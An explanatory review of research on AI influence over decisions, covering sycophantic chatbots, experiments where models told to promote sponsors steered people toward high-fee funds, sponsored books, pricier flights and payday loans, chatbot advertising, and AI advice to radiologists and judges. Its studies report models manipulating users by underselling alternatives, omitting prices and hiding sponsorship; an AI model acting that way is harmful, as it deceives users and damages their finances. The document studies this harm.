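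People may also be worse at discounting flattery when the subject is personal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed one of their own disputes with a sycophantic chatbot. Warning them about the chatbot's sycophancy changed their opinion of it but not how much it influenced them.

Repeated conversations could make the problem worse. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a chatbot says only true things but selects those that support the user's growing belief. The user becomes increasingly convinced, and knowing that the chatbot is sycophantic helps only partly, because its answers still contain some real information. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants discussed each decision once, for a few minutes, so their results are weak evidence about someone who keeps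 returning to the same chatbot with the same grievance.

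## Advice that serves someone else's interest

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with the user. If a chatbot's owner earns commissions, its advice may instead favour the options that pay them, and the user usually cannot tell. Steering means moving a user towards an option that the adviser's owner or sponsor has chosen. It can be honest or dishonest, and it can be harmless, since the sponsor's product may be just what the user needs.

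### One kettle and five kinds of influence

Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot for a quiet kettle. The shop sells a basic kettle for £30 and a better one for £45, and earns more on the better one.

| Kind of influence | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Information | Lists both kettles with their prices, noise levels and guarantees |
| Persuasion | Argues that the £45 kettle is worth the money because it is quieter |
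| Nudging | Shows the £45 kettle first, or puts it in her basket unless she changes it |
| Steering | Does any of these things because the shop earns more on the £45 kettle |
| Manipulation | Pretends that only two are left, or plays on a groundless fear that cheap kettles catch fire |

Steering depends on who chose the product the chatbot is leading her towards, while the other terms describe how it tries to influence her. The shop could steer her using only true information, by giving both kettles' noise levels but omitting that the cheap one boils faster. Showing the quietest kettle first is a nudge for her benefit, like a sensible pension default. If the chatbot orders the kettles by commission, the same nudge is also steering.

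Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how each affects the user's reasoning. Rational persuasion has an open goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so it works only if she still finds those reasons convincing after examining them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, such as that only two kettles are left. Coercion takes options away, as the shop would if it refused to sell her the cheap kettle.

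Some cases are hard to classify. If everything the chatbot tells her about the £45 kettle is true but she doesn't know about the shop's margin, she is reasoning from true premises towards a goal that someone has hidden from her. That falls short of rational persuasion, though it is very different from the invented shortage. Nudges are also hard to classify. A default works through inertia, which is a bias, so a strict reader of the definition could call many nudges manipulative, but Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as a separate category.

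One rough check is whether she would change her mind if she learned how the chatbot had influenced her. She probably wouldn't mind much about the order of the list, but she would be less forgiving if she found out that the warehouse held 200 kettles.

### Why a dominated option is a clean test of harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome because manipulating the shopper wrongs her even if she ends up with a good kettle. Outcomes are hard to judge because tastes differ. Quiet mornings may be worth £15 to her, and the chatbot may have helped her realise it.

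But suppose the shop sells the same kettle under two brand names, at £30 and at £45, with the same guarantee. The £45 version is a dominated option, because no preference for a quieter kettle or attitude to risk would make it a sensible purchase. The chatbot has harmed customers if more of them buy the £45 version after talking to it, and helped them if fewer do.

For an experiment, the dominated option also has to be hard to spot, or nobody would need advice. Greubel and colleagues created one using two funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees. Each fund charges a fixed order commission on every contribution, plus a percentage of the final value.

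The arithmetic is easier to follow with illustrative fees. Fund A charges a commission of 1 per contribution and 9% at the end. Fund B charges 3 per contribution and 3% at the end. Each contribution then grows to:

final value = (contribution − commission) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

| Contribution | Fund A, before growth | Fund B, before growth | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
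| 20 | (20 − 1) × 0.91 = 17.29 | (20 − 3) × 0.97 = 16.49 | A |
| 50 | (50 − 1) × 0.91 = 44.59 | (50 − 3) × 0.97 = 45.59 | B |

Index growth multiplies the value of both funds equally, so it can't change which is better. A contribution of 20 becomes 34.58 in fund A and 32.98 in fund B if the index doubles, and about 8.65 and 8.25 if it halves. For a contribution of x, the funds are equal when (x − 1) × 0.91 = (x − 3) × 0.97, which gives x ≈ 33.33. Fund A is better for smaller contributions and fund B for larger ones.

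One shortcut is to express the commission as a percentage of the contribution and add the two fees. For a contribution of 20, the total is 5% + 9% = 14% for A and 15% + 3% = 18% for B. The shortcut gives the right answer here because the two fees multiply to the same number for both funds (1 × 9% and 3 × 3%). Few people would think of this shortcut, and someone who only compares 9% with 3% will always choose B.

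### A chatbot with a fund to promote

In the experiment, one fund charged a commission of 2 plus 9% of the contribution and the other charged 6 plus 3%, the same percentages again, so the second fund was better for contributions above about 67. Investors had 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first decided how much of it to put into the index every period, and then saw the fees. Their final savings determined part of their pay.

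Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 played investors and the others played banks or financial advisers. Some investors chose a fund alone, and the rest had to discuss the choice with a human adviser or a chatbot first. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, had access to the investor's contribution and both sets of fees. Greubel and colleagues instructed it to promote one of the funds, picked at random, but gave it no arguments or tactics. Human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

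Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows what happened with advice.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. If p is the share of conversations in which a chatbot like this promotes the better fund, it helps investors overall when:

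23.6 × p > 29.3 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 55%. A bank that promotes whichever fund pays it more could easily fall below that. The mistakes in the experiment were fairly small, though. Someone who put in the full 100 each period and chose the worse fund ended up with about 2% less.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make people more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. However, investors didn't learn how big the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so they knew that the advice might be slanted but not towards which fund. An investor who learns that the bank gets £2.50 if she picks fund A could discount advice to pick it, but the experiment didn't test that kind of disclosure.

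Human advisers moved people in the same directions, but less. The gap was smaller but remained when the researchers recruited professional financial advisers. The chatbot wrote longer messages than the human advisers but exchanged about as many, used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about as often. Ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness accounted for a considerable share of the gap. GPT-5 mini produced those ratings, so the model was partly rating its own output.

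Each fund has one fee that is lower than the other fund's, so a chatbot can recommend the worse fund by citing its lower fee, without saying anything false.

In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), about 28% of people who contributed less chose the better fund on their own, and good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this to more than 74%. Among those who contributed more, over 87% chose the better fund on their own, but under 50% did after misleading AI advice. The university concludes that biased AI can steer even financially capable people away from good decisions.

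That may be right, but fund A was the better choice for small contributions and B for large ones. The figures therefore imply that about 72% of the small contributors and 87% of the large ones chose B when they had no advice. Many people seem to have chosen the lower percentage fee however much they were investing. The large contributors did know more about finance on average, but some of them probably chose B just because its percentage fee was lower, so they would be easy to talk out of it.

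### Sponsored books

Most shopping has no dominated option, so it is easier to measure whether advice influenced a choice than whether it harmed the buyer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. People who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

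One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. In one version, the chatbot put a sponsored book first but described it neutrally. In the other versions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books and varied how open it was about this.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
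|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The five models persuaded about equally well.

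Detection accuracy is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the failures. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

The models promoted sponsored books mostly by underselling the others. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and tied the books to the reader's tastes. They described the other books flatly and added caveats and warnings, but rarely made things up. Conversations with more caveats about the other books, or duller descriptions of them, were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, though Salvi and colleagues can't rule out that some readers both prompted such replies and were easier to persuade. When a chatbot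 simply says less about the alternatives, the reader has no claim to check.

The label and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The paper's standard errors are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The groups with and without labels also took part in separate studies, a few weeks apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels don't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. Telling the model to hide its intent lowered its success much more, because a chatbot has to be fairer to the other books to go unnoticed.

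After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. This comes close to the check suggested for the kettle, which was whether people stick with a choice after learning how it came about. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

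Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots genuinely persuaded people, since they stood by these choices as often as by their own. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book from the start, so few of them felt strongly about it. The sponsored books were also ordinary, popular titles. A saver who discovers that a chatbot talked her into a high-fee fund has more reason to feel cheated.

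### A goal is enough

Software could learn to exploit people's choices before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan described a system that steered people by timing payouts. They gave it a target but not a method for reaching it. They trained one neural network to predict people's choices and a second to find payout patterns that would shift the first network's choices, and those patterns then shifted people's choices too.

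Two later experiments tested whether a goal is also enough to make a language model steer people towards bad choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary problems. Some people chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to respond to a personal difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget.

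Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o and rated them again. A neutral version of the model was meant to help them. A second version had a hidden goal, defined by points. It earned 100 points if the user came to prefer one specific harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

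| What happened to people's preferences | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics did not increase these rates. About 87% of people whose adviser had a hidden goal found the adviser helpful, for both purchases and personal problems.

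Participants were acting out someone else's needs and had nothing at stake, which probably made them easier to influence. The researchers also decided which responses to a quarrel were harmful. They included withdrawing from the friend, a judgement that is reasonable in general but wrong for some friendships. Even with the neutral version, more than a quarter of conversations about purchases ended with a move to a harmful option.

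Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investing and health. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive instead. A comparison group read cards that were also one-sided.

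In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, when the model was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions often influenced people about equally. In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars, or 100,000 rupees in India, between a steady fund and a risky one. Both versions got more people than the cards did to switch their preference and to stake a small bonus on their choice, with no detectable difference between the versions.

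In health, by contrast, only the version with manipulative instructions made people switch to another food supplement more often than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were also associated with less success. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore give an auditor a poor measure of how much a chatbot influences people. The investing result doesn't show harm, because a sensible person could prefer either fund.

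### When the company only makes a suggestion

A company might tell its chatbot which products earn it money without ordering it to push them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models on this milder kind of instruction. Each model acted as a booking assistant choosing between two flights. One cost nearly twice as much as the other, and its airline paid the booking company a commission. The instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but let it decide.

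Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The two flights were meant to differ only in price, so the expensive one was close to a dominated option for the customer.

The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). To find out what they were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

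log-odds of recommending the expensive flight = α + β × (cheap price − expensive price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × expensive price

α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its weight on the customer's loss, and γ is its weight on the company's gain. Most models had a substantial basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight and also gave weight to the customer's loss. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This looks more like following an instruction than trying to maximise the company's profit, although models that already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time had little room to respond to a higher commission.

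In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price but almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

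No customers took part, so these rates measure how often the models gave biased recommendations, not how often people made bad purchases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### If somebody told the models to steer

The researchers in these experiments told every model what to promote, so the results can't show that chatbots steer people without such instructions. The comparison conditions suggest that these models mostly didn't steer people when they weren't told to. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it was right for 99% of 1,000 contributions. Salvi and colleagues' models described sponsored and other books in much the same language when they weren't instructed to promote the sponsored ones.

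But commercial advisers are the kind that get such instructions. A company can write one in a sentence, and its customers can't read it. In the experiments, that sentence needed to contain very little. GPT-5 mini needed no arguments, a list of tactics did not help GPT-4o, and most of Wu and colleagues' models needed only encouragement.

The results of one of Wu and colleagues' tests are harder to explain as obedience. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the models were instructed to promote payday lenders (companies that make short-term, very expensive loans) only when "necessary for the user's benefit". The models could therefore have followed the instruction without mentioning the loans, but nine of the ten tested recommended them more than 60% of the time. The exception, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1% of trials.

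That kind of restraint may not hold under a firmer instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the five models in the book experiment, which explicitly instructed models to persuade, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them. Telling models to put the customer first does not always work either. Many models recommended the expensive flight less often when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

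Users can counter sponsored recommendations with their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A table probably helps because it has the same columns for every product, which makes the alternatives harder to neglect. But it only helps people who suspect they need it, and few of the people choosing books suspected anything.

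So the objection is right about the models' default behaviour, but it shifts responsibility to the companies that instruct them. The experiments can't show how often companies give such instructions.

### Advertising in chatbots by late 2026

The best-documented case is ChatGPT. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* dates the launch of ChatGPT's advertising platform to February 2026. By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

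Advertising on ChatGPT has grown fast. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and ads in 89 countries, though The Information counts 83. The ads appear on the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) analyse who sees them in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

OpenAI selects ChatGPT's ads separately from its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to look for matching ads. A language model also interprets the conversation and suggests candidate ads. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) adds that advertisers can't see the queries their ads are matched to.

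If the separation works as described, these ads resemble the books a chatbot merely placed first, which people chose only slightly more often than chance. They are very different from the chatbot that argued for its sponsor. None of these accounts reports that an advertiser has changed what ChatGPT recommends. An outsider would find that hard to check, however. Salvi and colleagues point out that such a system is difficult to audit without access to its goals and records.

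Other companies have a commercial interest in what their chatbots recommend, even without separate ads. Wu and colleagues mention the travel and shopping assistants of Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon, whose owners profit from what customers buy. Greubel and colleagues cite Bank of America's assistant, Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. Erica gives prewritten responses, so it can't make up its own argument for buying a fund. A company may be able to profit from slanted advice, but that isn't evidence that its assistant gives any.

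The closest match to the experiments is "Sponsored Agents", a product that OpenAI was testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* says that people who click on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Having clicked on an ad, they have at least some warning about whose interests the agent serves. But more than half of the readers who saw a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

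## Machine advice to judges, doctors and other professionals

Most of the people who chose sponsored books or high-fee funds in these experiments had no special training and were deciding only for themselves. A judge or a doctor has years of practice, makes decisions about other people, and may have to explain a bad decision afterwards. Professionals might therefore use advice more carefully. They might also trust it less because they trust their own judgement more, or follow it because it gives them something else to blame.

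### Two ways to judge a person with an AI adviser

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw an AI's predictions were right 69% of the time. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the people who saw its predictions would have done better by always following them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses "augmentation" for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the two together do better than either alone. It reports effects in Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

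| Person with AI compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people performed better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is a little harsh, because researchers pick the better performer after the experiment, and its result may partly reflect luck. It also matters less where the AI can't decide alone. A hospital that needs a doctor's signature on every diagnosis mainly wants to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it.

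The kind of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better of the two when people had to choose among fixed options (−0.27), and slightly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though the latter result could be due to chance. Most professional decisions in this section are choices among fixed options.

People working with AI did best when they were better at the task than the AI was. In an experiment with bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, that would be encouraging for professionals. But part of the pattern may arise because people tend to stay close to their own first answer, which reduces their accuracy only a little when they are better than the AI and a lot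 when they are worse. This tendency can't explain the bird photograph results, because people with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

The type of participant made no significant difference to the results. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the doctors and online workers in these experiments mostly did different tasks with different software.

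### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. Some X-rays came with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The radiologists gave the probability that the patient had each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

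Medical records were little use for establishing the right diagnosis, because some chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients who already seem ill. So the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The experiment therefore measured accuracy as agreement with those specialists.

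By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's assessment with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

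Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but harmed those who would have been confident that the patient was healthy.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule. They used log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, because Bayes' rule then becomes simple addition:

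log-odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from her own reading

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 both to her own reading of the X-ray and to the AI's evidence, counting only what that evidence adds to her reading. The weights that best fitted the radiologists were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI's evidence, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also behaved as if its evidence were independent of theirs, though both came from the same X-ray.

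A hypothetical case shows how these two mistakes work together. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist thinks a patient has a 5% chance of it. The AI puts the chance at 30%. Taken alone, a rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the AI's estimate reflects something she missed, she should raise hers from 5% to 17%. If it reflects only a shadow that she had already examined and explained, she should stay at 5%. With b at 0.26 and, for simplicity, d at 1, she goes to 7% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

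The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues analysed in theory and that professional training evidently doesn't remove. Professionals who gave the AI too little weight would still move in the right direction, so that alone would not make anyone worse off.

Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference to their results. The participants might have been careless because no patient's treatment depended on their answers, but they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before.

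Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be better to assign many more cases to radiologists using the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better system would deserve even more weight than these radiologists gave it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

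The largest trial of AI in cancer screening had a much better result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
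| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The researchers could check the radiologists against cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years, instead of relying on a panel's opinion. The higher detection rate is statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers, which are found between screenings, is not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes that difference as a 12% reduction, but the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of establishing that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

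The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. According to ecancer, radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Those with AI therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers in total, with the same 82 appearing later, its detection rate would have been about 77%. The remaining extra cancers may have been ones that would have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused trouble. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor such overdiagnosis.

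The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI without sending a larger share of healthy women for needless tests, while the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing on average. The workflow probably explains much of the difference. In Sweden, the AI first sorted the mammograms by risk, then one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. This cut the number of readings by about 44% and concentrated the second readings on the women most likely to have cancer, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give the AI.

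The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, which a radiologist can look at again and judge for herself. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw only a probability, such as 30%, that they could average with their own estimate.

The two studies also used different AI systems and looked for different diseases, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the workflow alone. The Swedish trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, and many women in the AI group had their mammograms read by only one radiologist, while the others had two. Its results don't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking them. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than the better of the two alone.

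*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many. Both results were within the margin the researchers had set for being no worse than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results before giving their own, so the AI couldn't sway them.

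### Where doctors gain from AI and where they don't

In colonoscopy, too, the doctor can check what the AI points out. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software highlighted possible growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

Diagnosing a patient from a written case is harder to divide between doctor and machine. In the only randomised trial of this that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have gained 18 points by copying its answers. That score doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace doctors, because in a real clinic somebody first has to ask the patient the right questions. A newer model would probably score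 higher, but that wouldn't help doctors who don't act on its answers.

Doctors can also follow AI when they shouldn't. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers of mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in how to use AI.

Using AI may also weaken professionals' own skills. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in their work. The study only compared the periods before and after, so other changes may explain the fall. If using AI does weaken skills, trials that compare doctors with and without it will increasingly overstate its benefit, because the doctors working without it will be getting worse.

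### What counts as a right decision in court

A radiologist can at least compare her answer with a specialist's, but if a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have come back to court. The judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can see, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) add in *Man and Machine* that judges may care about more than risk. A judge who gives a long sentence to a man unlikely to offend again may have wanted to punish a serious crime, so the sentence isn't necessarily a failed prediction.

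Three studies of American courts approached these problems differently. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines sentencing in Virginia. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who overrode an algorithm when setting bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

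| Study | What counted as a good result | How it handled outcomes nobody saw |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Doleac | Less reoffending and less imprisonment | For simulations, assumed that prisoners would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score |
| Angelova and colleagues | Less misconduct before trial | Compared judges who received cases at random |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Cash bail only for people who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime | Compared random groups of cases with and without the algorithm's advice |

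### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's risk scores were meant to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In an earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, although they seemed to use the scores less over time. But neither reoffending nor imprisonment fell detectably.

Judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations in consistent ways. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of Stevenson and Doleac's study, age, employment and marital status all predicted more lenient departures, while black defendants got longer sentences than the algorithm implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but increased sentences for young people.

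Whether the judges were wrong to be lenient to the young depends on what a sentence is for. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's risk score. A judge may still be lenient because a young defendant is less to blame or has more to lose from prison. That judge would be pursuing a different aim, not misusing the advice. This argument would not justify the longer sentences for black defendants if race itself was the reason, though the judges may also have known things that the researchers didn't.

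The simulation is less certain than the rest of the study. Judges see things that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's threats in court. If the people judges imprison are more dangerous than others with the same score, the assumption in the table makes releasing them look safer than it would be.

### Judges who override an algorithm on bail

Bail decisions are easier to study than sentencing decisions because the law generally requires judges to consider fewer factors. When courts also assign cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then learn about defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed by looking at those a lenient judge released.

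Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 10 commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 90 of a similar 100, of whom 18 commit misconduct. The lenient judge released 20 more people, with 8 more cases of misconduct, so about 40% of the extra people committed misconduct. This assumes that the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did. The comparison also gives no direct evidence about the ten people both judges would have jailed.

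Using random assignment, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant private information, and they overreacted less to striking events.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. The study covered only 62 judges, so the description of the best 10% is based on about six people. Still, the findings are consistent with the view that people should depart from good advice only when they know something relevant that the software doesn't.

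The 90% figure applies only to the judges' overrides. A judge who overrides badly in ten cases out of a hundred may still handle the other ninety well.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial covered 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation and a Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrestee's risk using age and eight or so facts about past charges and convictions. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything.

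The researchers couldn't observe how the people who got cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. But they didn't need to know this to tell whether the advice changed the number of mistakes. Suppose the results for two random groups of 100 people look like this:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 15 | 13 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 60 | 59 |
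| Cash bail | 25 | 28 |

Random assignment means that, apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If that number is 80, the judge wrongly imposed cash bail on 20 of them without advice and on 21 with it. If it is 70, the numbers are 10 and 11. Either way, the judge wrongly imposed cash bail on one more person with advice but wrongly granted signature bonds to two fewer, so total mistakes fell by one. The method assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, which might not be true if the judge told them about the advice.

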